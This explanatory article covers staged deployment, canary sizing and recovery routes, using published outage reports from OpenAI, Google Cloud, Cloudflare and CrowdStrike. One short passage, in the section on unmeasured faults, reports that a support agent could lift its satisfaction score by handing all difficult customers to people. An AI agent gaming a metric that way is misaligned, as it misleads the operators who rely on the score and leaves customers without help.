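# Staged deployment and tested fallback paths for automated systems

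## What is a recovery route, and why does it fail when it is needed?

In a staged deployment, or *staged rollout*, engineers release a change to a small share of a system's machines or users first, and widen the release only while agreed measurements stay healthy. The first group is the *canary*, and engineers compare it with a group that has not received the change. Engineers release changes in stages to limit the *blast radius*, the share of users, machines or data that a single fault can harm. If a fault gets past the stages, the organisation needs a *recovery route*, which consists of the access, tools, stored versions, capacity and people required to get from a failed state to a working one.

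Outsiders learn about staged deployment and fallback paths largely from reports that companies publish about their own failures. OpenAI wrote one of the more useful reports after 11 December 2024, when all its services, including ChatGPT, failed or slowed down for an afternoon and part of an evening.

### OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024

OpenAI runs its models on hundreds of clusters, groups of machines ("nodes") that the open-source program Kubernetes manages together. A cluster has two layers. The *data plane* does the work users see, such as generating an answer. The *control plane* manages the cluster by configuring it, starting and removing programs, and tracking what runs where. Control planes are more likely to fail because they have more workflows and databases, according to *Control planes and data planes*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. So engineers try to build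 data planes that keep running when the control plane stops.

The change that caused the outage was a telemetry service, a program that collects measurements from every cluster. OpenAI wanted it to improve reliability. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), engineers tried the program on a staging (test) cluster on 10 December and saw no problem. They merged the change at 2:23 pm Pacific time the next day, and the deployment pipeline applied it to every cluster between 2:51 and 3:20. OpenAI elsewhere gives the deployment time as 3:12, but that is hard to reconcile with an alert at 3:13 and the delay of up to twenty minutes that it also reports.

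Once installed, the program made every node send the control plane requests that took more work to answer in larger clusters. If the work per request grew in proportion to the number of nodes, the total load grew with the square of that number, so a cluster of 2,000 nodes would carry 400 times the load of a cluster of 100. *Breaking down OpenAI's outage* (Mauskop, 2024) gives a possible explanation. Kubernetes does not index its records by node, so a monitoring program that requests a list of what is running on its own node can make the control plane read the list for the whole cluster and discard most of it. Mauskop works for the hosting company Render and bases this explanation on its experience, not on OpenAI's records. Before the rollout, OpenAI's engineers had checked how much processor time and memory the new program would use, but not how it would affect the control plane.

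Caching hid the damage at first. Programs in a cluster find each other through DNS, a directory that turns a service's name into a network address, and in OpenAI's clusters DNS depended on the control plane. But each node kept a cache of addresses it had already looked up, so services could still reach each other for a while after DNS stopped working. The cached addresses expired over about 20 minutes. If the first clusters to receive the program overloaded immediately, at 2:51, their last cached addresses expired at about 3:11. The first alert fired at 3:13, 22 minutes into the 29-minute rollout. Empty caches also multiplied the load on the DNS servers, which put more load on the control plane.

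Mauskop disputes one detail. He argues that a DNS server needs the Kubernetes control plane when it starts, but can answer from memory once it is running. He suspects that OpenAI ran its DNS servers on the control plane's own machines, a common default, so that they restarted along with it. Render had the same problem in 2022, moved its DNS servers off those machines, and contained the damage when several of its control planes failed together in May 2024. Mauskop's explanation is a well-informed guess about someone else's system. If he is right, the outage required a poor configuration choice as well as a bad change.

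OpenAI's monitoring alerted engineers three minutes before customers saw the first errors, and at 3:16 the engineers knew the cause. They had to remove the program, but removing a program from a Kubernetes cluster requires the control plane, which was too overloaded to respond. This is a *circular dependency*, in which repairing a component requires that same component to be working. OpenAI calls the result "the locked out effect".

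The engineers tried to regain access in three ways at once. They shrank clusters to reduce the total load, blocked network access to the control plane's administrative interface to keep out new resource-intensive requests, and added capacity to the servers behind that interface so that they could work through the backlog and accept the fix. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) notes that improvised moves like these are gambles. Adding capacity may have backfired, since Mauskop thinks it could have restarted the DNS servers.

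The first cluster recovered at 4:36, eighty minutes after the diagnosis. Some clusters still had problems because their services all tried to download what they needed at once and hit resource limits, so engineers had to intervene manually. The last cluster recovered at 7:38.

OpenAI promised five remedies:

- phased rollouts for all infrastructure configuration changes, with monitoring of the clusters themselves as well as the services on them;
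- tests in which the data plane has to run without the control plane, and tests in which engineers release a bad change on purpose to see whether their systems detect it and roll it back;
- emergency access to the control plane's servers in any circumstances;
- a data plane that no longer needs the control plane for critical work;
- faster recovery, through better caching, limits on the rate of start-up requests, and regular drills in which engineers replace a whole cluster.

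The emergency access on that list is called *break-glass access*. It bypasses the normal sign-in and approval systems and leaves a record for later review. Google (2024) describes a strict version. Google staff need a colleague's approval to open a command line on a production machine, except during a lockout. For lockouts, Google keeps special keys offline on tamper-resistant hardware and logs the full session whenever someone uses them.

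A promise to fix a recovery route is weak evidence that the route will work. Late on 9 June 2025, a routine operating-system update caused many of the GPU machines that run OpenAI's models to lose their network connections, and OpenAI wrote that a lack of break-glass tooling had lengthened the recovery. That tooling would have restored connections on individual machines, whereas the December promise concerned the control plane, so the episode does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise. It does suggest that the company had fixed the recovery route that failed last time but had not yet checked the others. A year later, after a configuration rollout exhausted capacity in shared infrastructure, OpenAI (2026) again promised stronger canaries and rollout controls.

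### Rollback and fallback

On 11 December the engineers wanted a *rollback*, a return to an earlier version of a system's code, settings, model or data. The usual target is the *last known good configuration*, the most recent settings under which someone saw the system work. On 9 July 2025, OpenAI rolled back a faulty code change that had reached a control plane cluster, without much difficulty. According to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025), gpt-4.1-mini had trouble for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT Search for about 35.

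A rollback also has to stay in place. In the early hours of 25 July 2026, OpenAI's engineers took 51 minutes to roll back an incompatible configuration. An hour and a half later, users were seeing errors again because an automated deployment had restored it. OpenAI (2026) traced this to an undetected bug in the deployment system, which kept the engineers' block from stopping the deployment. Such a bug is a *latent fault*, a defect already installed that does nothing until a particular condition occurs, which in this case was the engineers needing the block.

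A *fallback* is a different way of providing a function while the usual way is unavailable. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* gives the example of airport staff writing flight information on whiteboards when the display boards go out. The whiteboards are harder to read and keep current, and easier to get wrong. But they let passengers find their gates without anyone returning the display boards to an earlier version.

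*Failover* means moving work from a failed component to its fallback. AWS uses the word only for switching to another copy of the same thing. OpenAI's engineers were attempting failover in that sense from 3:27 pm on 11 December, when they began moving traffic away from the broken clusters. A rollback helps only if a change caused the failure, while a fallback can help whatever the cause, though it usually provides poorer service.

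### Where the AI sits

Organisations put AI models into automated systems in three different roles, and the recovery route depends on the role.

A model may perform the service itself, for instance by answering a company's customers. If it goes down, the company needs a fallback, such as another supplier's model, a simpler program or a person. But another supplier's model may go down at the same time too. Știrile ProTV's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude și Grok au picat la nivel mondial* reported that on one day in September 2026, complaints about ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini on the tracking site DownDetector all peaked within about 80 minutes. OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed errors on their own status pages. The evidence for Gemini is thin, because complaints peaked at 435, compared with almost 38,000 for ChatGPT, and people sometimes blame the wrong product. Nobody named a shared cause. If there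 was one, this was a *common-cause failure*, in which one event disables both a component and its backup. But a rush of users from one chatbot to the others might look much the same.

A model may also write or deploy changes. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes an agent (a model that acts through software tools) that manages canary traffic for a new feature, watches for problems, and turns the feature up or down automatically. The service can be healthy while the agent is faulty or missing. Recovery then requires earlier versions that people can restore without the agent, someone who understands the agent's changes well enough to choose which to reverse, and a reliable way to stop the agent. OpenAI did not attribute its July 2026 outage to an AI model, but any automated deployer can reapply a change that engineers have just removed.

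The model may also help repair failures. The same Anthropic team uses Claude as first responder when its testing and deployment systems break. In an article promoting the product, Anthropic reports a median of 14 minutes from the opening of an incident to Claude's first analysis. *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a 2026 conference talk by Palcuie, is more guarded. Palcuie, whose job at Anthropic is to keep Claude running, now turns to Claude before his monitoring dashboards because it reads logs faster than any person, but he finds it worse at identifying causes. When the servers lose a store of intermediate results and have to redo the work, requests and errors rise together, and Claude repeatedly misdiagnoses this as growth in demand that requires more servers. He has corrected it six or seven times. He also worries that engineers who leave the easy incidents to a model will be out of practice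 for the hard ones.

When Claude is down, Palcuie has to fix it without Claude. The recovery route for a repair model is therefore people who can still diagnose faults by hand, using logs and dashboards that do not depend on the model. Faster diagnosis also shortens only part of an outage. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI's engineers identified the cause three minutes after the first alert but took over four hours to finish the repair.

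A single supplier may fill more than one of these roles. On 1 December 2026, according to International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?*, OpenAI had errors in ChatGPT conversations and in starting or resuming tasks in Codex, its coding agent. Separately, that same morning, most of its hosted code and security reviews of private repositories were failing at elevated rates. A firm that relied on all of these could have lost, at the same time, the service, the tool for writing a repair and the check on that repair. OpenAI had not given a cause when the article appeared.

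### Three questions

OpenAI's change reached some clusters before others. To catch this fault, an early stage needed at least one large cluster, a wait longer than the life of the cached addresses, and a measurement of load on the control plane. The wait was too short and the load was not measured. OpenAI had also had a warning that cluster size mattered. *Elevated Error Rate for ChatGPT and API* (OpenAI, 2024) records that sixteen days earlier, another change had passed safely through small clusters and then overwhelmed the control plane in three of the largest. Surfing Complexity argues that even a canary with real traffic cannot reveal a problem that appears only under full load. That is true when the load falls on something the whole fleet shares. Here each cluster had its own control plane, so one large cluster would probably have been enough, though the size and length of a first stage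 have to be calculated. Even when staging works, a fault can still affect much of the service. In another incident, OpenAI paused a rollout before it reached more clusters, but the ones already targeted carried a large portion of the traffic.

OpenAI could not undo its change without the part that had failed. Google did better in an older incident, described in its *Emergency Response*. A configuration change released worldwide sent Google's public-facing systems into a crash loop, and many internal applications went down with them. Within five minutes, the engineer responsible pushed a second change that reversed the first. Google reports that its command-line tools and alternative access methods for such occasions worked, though engineers needed more practice with them. It also credits luck, since the engineer happened to be following the channels where colleagues were complaining. Much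 of Google's troubleshooting software depended on the crashing jobs, so a longer outage would have been far harder to debug. AWS's *Static stability* advises keeping control planes out of the recovery path altogether, for instance by having spare machines running before anyone needs them.

A recovery route can fail because nobody has tested it. OpenAI said it would test a data plane without its control plane in future, and conceded that it did not yet have a mechanism for reaching an overloaded control plane. During a planned exercise, Google's engineers blocked access to one test database out of a hundred, and within minutes users inside and outside the company lost access to key systems. The engineers called off the exercise and tried to reverse the permissions change, but the reversal failed because nobody had tested the procedure. They restored access within an hour by using a different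 method of restoring permissions, which they had already tested.

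## How does a staged rollout catch a fault, and which faults does it miss?

OpenAI's telemetry program reached every cluster within half an hour, too fast for engineers to compare clusters with and without it. A staged rollout leaves time for that comparison, but engineers will find a fault only if it appears on the first few machines before the rollout continues, occurs often enough to stand out from ordinary errors, and affects something they measure.

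### Replay, canary and waves

The earliest stage can test the new version without exposing users to it. In a *shadow* run, engineers send copies of live requests to the new version and record its answers, but users receive only the old version's answers. *Replay* does the same with requests recorded earlier. Engineers at Meta send copied traffic to a separate tier of machines that runs the next release. They concede that engineers often can't build a test environment identical to production for large systems.

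Real requests are more varied than the ones testers think of, so a shadow run can find faults that written tests miss. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tried this with a simulated robot whose skills came as replaceable software modules. Shadow running revealed 40% of the harmful upgrades, which tests in an isolated "sandbox" had missed. That figure comes from six rounds of upgrades, repeated with 15 random seeds, and there is no reason to expect the same for a web service.

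Airbnb went through the whole sequence when it rebuilt its customer-support assistant. The old assistant used one large model to decide what to do and to write the reply, while the new one leaves the writing to a smaller model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*, report that the team first replayed production requests through both systems while customers received only the old system's answers. On about 1,000 replayed turns, the old system referred to a nonexistent support action 2.14% of the time, and the new one never did.

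But replay could not show whether customers would solve their problems, because a recorded customer cannot react to a reply they never received. To find out, the team released a canary to 5% of users, with an immediate fallback to the old system. Before the team widened the release, 28 reviewers also judged 1,173 conversations. One development version passed the checks for correctness and for sticking to its sources but failed a separate risk check, and the team held it back. The team released the later waves by region and language, and kept the old system available throughout the migration.

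The Brazilian bank Nubank works in a similar way. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, report that Nubank tried ten variants of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. Each variant that went live started at 1% of traffic and got more only later. The team had already discarded weak variants based on their offline scores.

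It is hard to choose how long to wait at each stage. A longer wait gives a fault more time to appear, but it also delays the new version for people who need it. Meta points out that other teams keep changing the same system and neighbouring systems during the wait, and these changes may affect the measurements too.

### Cloudflare's health-mediated deployment

Cloudflare runs a network between websites and their visitors, with data centres in hundreds of cities. It releases software several times a day through a system it calls Health Mediated Deployment. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the team that owns a service must decide in advance which measurements indicate success or failure, how the release widens, and what happens if it fails. The new version goes first to the traffic of Cloudflare's own employees and then to growing percentages of customers, starting with those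 on the free plan. If a step fails, the system automatically restores the previous version and can page the team. Teams set their own waiting times and error tolerances, and some set tolerances so tight that they cause false alarms.

In *Scaling with safety*, Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues give an example of such a measurement. The share of requests that ended in a server error over the last ten minutes must stay below 0.1%. Suppose a service normally fails on 0.05% of requests. If a new version fails on 1%, the ten-minute average passes the limit after about half a minute. If it fails on 0.15%, that takes five minutes. If it fails on 0.09%, the average never passes the limit, although errors have nearly doubled.

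Engineers can catch that last case by comparing updated machines with those still running the old version, instead of using a fixed limit. Meta uses both methods and found that comparisons catch regressions much better and need less upkeep. Engineers have to measure the updated machines separately. If 1% of the fleet runs the new version and 5% of the requests to those machines fail, the fleet's error rate rises by only 0.05 percentage points, which is easy to overlook.

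Cloudflare's system also checks its own alarms with *backtests*, which run the measurements on stored data from past incidents and calculate how long detection would have taken. Brahmbhatt and colleagues report that a batch of backtests once took about 30 hours and now takes two. Backtests are a good way to find a limit that is too loose, but they only cover the kinds of failure that the company has already had.

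For years, staged rollout applied to software but not to settings. A change to a setting reached 90% of Cloudflare's servers within seconds, and two such changes caused the company's outages of November and December 2025. Cloudflare then built Snapstone, a component that packages changes to settings and releases them gradually, with the same monitoring and automatic reversal that software gets. Teams choose what it protects, such as a data file or a single on-off switch. In May 2026 Cloudflare reported that this now covers its internal settings "in most cases", so some changes presumably still go out all at once.

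A gradual release does not help much if every customer depends on the same running copy of a program. Cloudflare has therefore split the system behind Workers, its service for running customers' code, into independent copies that serve different groups of customers. The copy that serves only free customers gets changes first and most often, while the copies for the most critical customers get them more slowly. Cloudflare started more than 50 deployments of this system in seven days, and many of the waves overlapped.

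Cloudflare expects that a breaking change to Workers would now affect only a small percentage of free customers before the system reversed it. That is plausible, but Cloudflare is predicting how well its own design will work, and it does not say in its post how many faults the system has caught or missed. Free customers also do not use paid features, so faults in those features will first appear among paying customers. When waves overlap, a rise in errors may come from any of several releases.

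### How many requests a canary needs

The size of a canary is partly a matter of arithmetic. Take the easy case first, a fault that produces something which never normally happens, such as a crash with a new error message. If it hits a share *p* of requests, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* requests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To make that chance 95%, *n* has to be about 3/*p*. A fault that hits one request in a thousand needs about 3,000 requests.

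Most faults are less distinctive. They add to errors that were already occurring, and engineers have to tell the increase from chance. If the normal error rate is p₁ and the new version's rate is p₂, the number of requests needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 means that a harmless release will falsely look significantly better or worse 5% of the time (5% two-sided significance). The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real (80% power).

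For a rise from 1% to 1.5%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.024675 ÷ 0.000025, or about 7,700 requests per group. For a rise from 1% to 1.1%, it gives 7.84 × 0.020779 ÷ 0.000001, or about 163,000. The second increase is a fifth as large but takes 21 times as many requests to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

The table shows how long a 1% canary would take to collect these numbers at two services, one with 10,000 requests per second and one with 10.

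| Effect of the fault | Requests needed in the canary | Time at the busy service | Time at the small service |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new kind of error on 1 request in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 seconds | 8 hours |
| Errors rise from 1% to 1.5% | 7,700 | 77 seconds | 21 hours |
| Errors rise from 1% to 1.1% | 163,000 | 27 minutes | 19 days |

A small company that copies a large company's percentages and waiting times may be testing almost nothing. Cloudflare's network handles millions of requests per second. At even one million per second, 1% of traffic would supply 163,000 requests in about 16 seconds, though any single service gets only part of that traffic. A small service needs a larger canary or a longer wait; otherwise it will catch only severe faults at this stage.

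The formula assumes that the two groups are the same size. If the comparison group is 99 times as large as the canary, the canary needs only about 4,700 requests to detect a rise from 1% to 1.5%. The formula also assumes that requests are independent, which is optimistic because one customer's broken program can send the same failing request a thousand times. Counting customers instead of requests is safer but gives a smaller sample.

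Airbnb's canary test of a new assistant had too few users to measure its effect precisely. At the end of the 5% stage, 1,346 users were on the new assistant and 1,328 on the old one. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of users who solved their problem without a person was 5.1 percentage points higher with the new assistant, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to +12. If the new assistant had been five points worse, a test this imprecise would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting it. The team treated the result as suggestive, and got a more certain result, with a smaller gain, when more users had the new assistant.

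A team that watches more measurements gets more false alarms. Suppose it watches 20 independent measurements and reverses the release if any one of them is significantly worse. At the 5% two-sided level, each has a 2.5% chance of looking worse by accident, so there is about a 40% chance that the team reverses a good release. It can reduce this chance by demanding stronger evidence from each measurement, but then the number of requests needed rises from 7,700 to about 14,700. Checking the same measurement every minute also increases the chance of a false alarm.

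Besides chance, false alarms can come from failures in other systems that the service depends on, according to Meta. At Nubank, an agent that explains products scored 1.5 points lower than its predecessor on the share of customers who didn't need a person. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to temporary failures of requests to the language model, but an automatic rule might have withdrawn the agent. Engineers begin to ignore alarms when too many are false, so Meta tracks how many of each check's alarms were real (its *precision*) and how many real faults the check caught (its *recall*).

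### How much harm an early stage prevents

Take the busy service again, with 10,000 requests per second, and a fault that makes one request in five fail. Suppose detecting and reversing it takes 15 minutes. At a 1% stage, 100 requests per second reach the new version and 20 of them fail, for a total of 18,000 failures over the 15 minutes. If the new version had received all the traffic, the total would be 1.8 million.

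That factor of 100 holds only if recovery takes equally long in both cases, but a full release may also disable the tools engineers need for the repair. If recovery then takes three hours, 21.6 million requests fail, 1,200 times as many as at the 1% stage.

The benefit is less obvious for small faults. If the error rate rises from 1% to 1.1%, 163,000 requests produce about 163 extra failures, whether they arrive over 27 minutes at a 1% stage or over 16 seconds across the whole service. The small stage reduces the harm done while the change is being reversed, but not the harm done before engineers have enough evidence. It also preserves a comparison group. After a full release, engineers can compare the new version only with the past, when traffic may have been different.

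All of this assumes that the fault shows itself during the stage. For Google in 2025 it did not.

### Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025

Ventrata, whose checkout pages and payments suffered in the outage, republished Google's full incident report on its status page as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). The report concerns Service Control, a program that checks each request to Google's cloud services against the customer's permissions and usage limits. Each region has its own copy of Service Control and its own policy database, but usage limits are global, so Google copies changes in the policy data to all regions almost instantly.

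On 29 May, engineers added a feature to Service Control that performed extra checks on usage limits. The new code had a fault that would crash the program if certain fields in a policy were blank. The engineers released the code region by region, as they should have, but it ran only when a policy called for it, and no such policy existed yet. Every region passed because the new code never ran.

At about 10:45 am Pacific time on 12 June, a source not identified in the report inserted a policy change with blank fields. Within seconds the data had reached every region, where Service Control read it, ran the new code for the first time, and crashed. It restarted, read the same data and crashed again.

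Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The new feature had a "red button", a switch that turned it off, but the switch was ready to go out only after about 25 minutes and had reached all regions after 40. The smaller regions then started to recover.

In some of the larger regions, including us-central1 in Iowa, the restart caused a second failure because the many copies of Service Control restarted at once and overloaded the database they read from. Service Control lacked the usual protection, *randomised exponential backoff*, in which each program waits a random time before it tries again and lengthens the wait after each failure. Engineers had to limit how fast the copies restarted and send some of the load to other databases, and us-central1 took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully.

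Customers had trouble finding out what was happening. Google's public status page ran on the infrastructure that had failed, so the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost it in the outage too.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) describes the May rollout as "staging land mines across regions". It also warns that a company can learn only so much about an incident when it has to publish quickly, and Google published its report within two days.

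A *feature flag*, a switch with which engineers turn on a feature gradually, in this case starting with Google's own projects, would have helped only if the bad policy had arrived while most regions still had the feature off. If engineers had turned the flag on everywhere by early June, with no policy that used the feature, they would have seen nothing wrong, and the blank fields would still have crashed every region on 12 June. This casts some doubt on Google's claim in the report that it would have caught the fault in staging if the new code had been behind a flag.

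A code change and a data change together took the service down everywhere, and Google staged only the code. Its promise to release globally copied data in steps, with time to check each one, seems to address this failure better than the flag does. Google also promised that Service Control would let requests through when one of its checks breaks.

Waiting longer would not have exposed the fault, even if the new code had sat in every region for a year. In the formula above, *p* was zero because no request triggered the fault, so more of the same requests would not have revealed it. Engineers have to trigger the code on purpose, by creating a policy that uses the new feature and then feeding it blank, missing and malformed values in one region. Counting how often the new code runs during each stage also helps, because a stage in which it never runs has not tested it.

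Sometimes the trigger for a fault is present but rare. On 27 February 2026, a settings change in a safety filter that serves all of Google's Gemini models caused trouble on "some specific requests" (Google Cloud, 2026). Those requests reduced the filter's capacity, so customers with ordinary requests began to get overload errors. The disruption lasted just under two hours, until engineers had reversed the change and added capacity. Google does not report how rare the requests were. If they had been one in a million, a canary would have needed about three million requests for a 95% chance of receiving one. Replaying a stored collection of unusual requests is much faster than waiting for them to arrive.

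### Faults that appear only at full size

Google's restart problem in Iowa and OpenAI's outage of December 2024 belong to a different class of fault. A test of Google's restart in a small region would have gone well, because small regions recovered without much trouble.

Faults that overload a shared resource are especially hard to catch. Suppose a database runs at 70% of its capacity, and a new version of a program sends it 50% more queries. When 1% of machines run the new version, the load rises to 70.35%, which nobody will notice. When all of them run it, the load reaches 105% and the database fails. The canary's error rate stays normal until a late wave, when most of the fleet already has the new version.

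Engineers can find this fault early by measuring how many queries each machine sends. An updated machine sends 50% more than its neighbours, which is already clear when the rollout has reached 1% of the fleet. They then have to multiply that increase by the size of the fleet and check whether the database can handle the extra load. If the load stays inside one cluster or region, they can include one of the largest clusters or regions in an early wave. Otherwise they need a test at full size, with artificial traffic or a planned restart of a whole region at a quiet hour. Such a test is expensive, and a test system of that size may still differ from the real one.

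### Delayed faults

Some faults take time to appear, as OpenAI's did, showing only once its caches expired. A program that slowly uses up memory may run for days before it fails. If it uses another 1% of a machine's memory each hour and 40% was free at the start, it will pass a 24-hour stage and crash on the second day.

Engineers can catch slower faults by making a stage last at least as long as the slowest process that the change could affect, such as the expiry of a cache, a nightly backup or a monthly billing run. Where that would mean holding every release for a month, which is impractical, they can leave the new version on a small group of machines for longer than the normal stage while the release proceeds elsewhere. This at least gives a warning before the whole fleet fails. They can also shorten the delay before a fault appears, for instance by clearing the caches on the canary machines,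 or watch for a trend instead of a limit. The memory fault above has used up an extra 6% after six hours, and a comparison with machines on the old version would show that long before anything crashed.

Frequent releases can hide a slow fault such as a memory leak. A program that restarts with a new version every few hours never runs long enough to fill its memory. The fault appears when releases stop, perhaps over a holiday, and there is no recent change to suggest the cause.

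### Faults that nobody measures

A release can also do harm while every measurement stays normal. Cloudflare's *post mortem* page mentions a change to 1.1.1.1, its public service for looking up internet addresses, that accidentally reordered the records in the service's answers. Some programs that received these answers could no longer find the sites they were looking up. A server that counts only its own errors could easily have recorded each of those answers as a success. To catch such a fault, engineers have to test from the receiving end, with the variety of programs that customers use, including old ones.

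The damage may also appear in another team's system. Because Meta does not expect the owner of a service to know everything that depends on it, its engineers use records of past outages to work out which systems affect each other, and they also check the health of the important related systems during a release. They can also set a check to fail when no data arrives, because a program that has crashed completely reports no errors and might otherwise pass.

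A single measurement of an AI assistant can improve for the wrong reason. Gupta and colleagues point out that a support agent can raise its satisfaction score by passing all the difficult customers to people, so Nubank also tracks how many customers never need a person. In Airbnb's canary, the share of replies in which the assistant offered to connect the customer to a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, which could have meant that people who needed help were not getting it. Zhao and colleagues therefore checked how often customers actually reached a person, and found that the rate had barely moved, from 8.56% to 8.20%.

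## How fast should an urgent or AI-written change move through the stages?

Releasing a change in stages delays it, which usually does little harm. But if the change repairs a security flaw that attackers are already using, most machines stay open to attack while they wait for it. Engineers have to weigh the chance that the fix is faulty against the damage the original problem will do before the fix arrives.

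### Comparing the expected losses

Staging is worth the delay when

(probability of a fault) × (loss if released everywhere − loss if caught early) > expected loss during the added delay

Suppose a fix has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault. The fault would cost $10 million if it reached every machine and $0.1 million if engineers caught it in the first stage. Staging the fix would therefore save an average of $99,000, which is 1% of $9.9 million. If staging delays the fix by four hours, and the original problem does $10,000 of expected harm per hour, the delay costs $40,000, so the engineers should still stage the fix.

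The answer reverses if the delay costs more than $24,750 an hour, the delay lasts longer than 9.9 hours, or the chance of a fault is below about 0.4%.

| Situation | Stages save | Delay costs | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | $99,000 | $40,000 | Stage |
| Attackers are using the flaw, at $50,000 an hour | $99,000 | $200,000 | Release at once |
| A well-tried change with a 0.2% fault chance | $19,800 | $40,000 | Release at once |
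| Attackers are using the flaw, but haste has raised the fault chance to 5% | $495,000 | $200,000 | Stage |

Delay does more harm when a change is urgent, but skipping tests to save time also makes a fault more likely. In the last row, the added risk from skipping tests outweighs the harm from delay, so the engineers should stage the fix even though attackers are active.

They can also shorten the stages instead of skipping them. The figures above are for stages that catch every fault. Suppose a one-hour stage catches 60% of serious faults and a four-hour stage catches 90%. With a 1% fault chance and a delay cost of $50,000 an hour, the first hour saves $59,400 and costs $50,000. The next three hours save another $29,700 and cost $150,000. The engineers should therefore wait one hour and then release the change. The first minutes of a stage are usually the most valuable, because a fault that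 crashes machines tends to do so at once.

Nobody knows these inputs precisely. A team can estimate the fault chance from its own record of failed changes, but the harm from delay is harder to estimate. As a rough guide, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026) cites the security firm VulnCheck's count of 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026, of which attackers were known to have used 1,363, or about 1.4%. At that rate, a few hours' delay adds little risk for most patches. However, the rate is an average, and some attacks go unnoticed.

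Releasing a patch can increase the danger to customers who don't have it yet. The L.A. Times' *'It's not fine'* (2026) reports a warning from Google that attackers now use AI to scan software updates, work out which flaw each one repairs, and build an attack on it. A company that sends a patch to 1% of its customers may therefore show attackers how to harm the other 99%. This matters less for a change to the company's own servers, because outsiders can't read the new code.

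### Cloudflare's outages of 18 November and 5 December 2025

In neither of Cloudflare's big outages in late 2025 did the change that failed really need to reach the whole network almost at once.

Cloudflare scores requests by how likely they are to come from a bot. The model that does this reads a file of *features*, the traits it uses to judge a request. Cloudflare sends out a new file every few minutes because attackers keep changing their tactics. As Cloudflare (2025) explains in its report on the November outage, a change to database permissions caused the query that builds the file to return duplicate entries. The file normally held about 60 features, and the program that read it had a limit of 200. The new file exceeded the limit and the program crashed. (Cloudflare also writes that the file doubled in size, which doesn't quite fit, since twice 60 is only 120.)

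Cloudflare was releasing the database change gradually, but this didn't protect its customers. Every five minutes, the query ran on either an updated or an old part of the database, and the file it produced, bad or good, went to the whole network. As a result, the whole network failed, recovered and failed again. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs outside its network, happened to go down at the same time. They restored an earlier file at 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the first errors, and the last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare later put the main failure at two hours and ten minutes, which is hard to match with its original timeline.

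If Cloudflare had tried each file in one data centre for five minutes first, the other data centres would have calculated bot scores from slightly older information. That seems a minor drawback, and the crash would have shown up quickly. Cloudflare has since conceded that near-instant global changes are "rarely necessary".

The December outage began with an emergency. React, a popular open-source framework for building websites, had a critical flaw. To protect customers who used it, Cloudflare wanted its firewall to inspect up to 1 megabyte of each request instead of 128 kilobytes. It released that change gradually. During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. They did not need the tool, so they switched it off through a system that sends changes to every server within seconds.

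The switch exposed a bug that had been in Cloudflare's older proxy software for years. Engineers had used the same kind of switch before, but never on this type of rule. Customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic began receiving errors. According to Cloudflare (2025), automated alerts led the company to declare an incident within three minutes, and the outage lasted 25 minutes.

The urgent change went through the stages and did no harm, but a minor cleanup, turning off a tool, took down more than a quarter of the traffic. The tool had no effect on customers, so leaving it on for another hour would have made almost no difference, unless it was holding up the React fix. After the November outage, Cloudflare had promised to stage changes like the cleanup, but it had not finished that work, which later produced Snapstone.

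There are still good reasons to keep a fast channel. Once engineers sent out the reversal in December, it reached the whole network in about a minute. Restoring settings that worked an hour ago is much less likely to cause a fault than deploying a new combination, and every minute of delay prolongs the outage. But using an off switch in a way nobody has tried before is a new change, and it should go through at least a short stage.

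In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely argues that smaller companies should not copy Cloudflare's remedy of staging every settings change, because it takes a lot of engineering work and then slows each deployment. If a company would lose at most $50,000 from a bad setting, and each change has a 1% chance of a fault, staging saves less than $500 per change. An engineer's time could easily cost more than that.

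### CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. On Windows, part of it is a *driver*, a program that works inside the core of the operating system, where a crash brings down the whole machine. CrowdStrike sends the driver small data files that describe suspicious behaviour, so that the company can respond to new attacks without changing the driver's code.

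One of these files required the driver to compare 21 values, but the driver's code supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the mismatch to a February release. Earlier files and the tests had allowed any value in the 21st position, so the driver had never had to read it. The program that checked new files was written as if the driver would supply all 21 values, so it approved the July file. When the driver tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed.

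This resembles Google's June 2025 fault, in which new data triggered defective code that was already installed everywhere. A staged release of the July file would have caught the problem, because affected machines crashed soon after receiving the file, but CrowdStrike did not stage these files at the time. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows machines went into a loop of crashing and restarting.

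CrowdStrike could not fix most of these machines just by sending them a corrected file. The driver loads before ordinary programs when a computer starts, so that it can catch malware that also starts early. On an affected machine, it loaded, read the faulty file and crashed Windows again, often before the machine could download the replacement. Technicians had to start such machines in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. If that took 15 minutes per machine, fixing 8 million machines would take two million hours. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that over 97% of Windows machines were back online after five days and about 99% after ten, compared with the week before the update.

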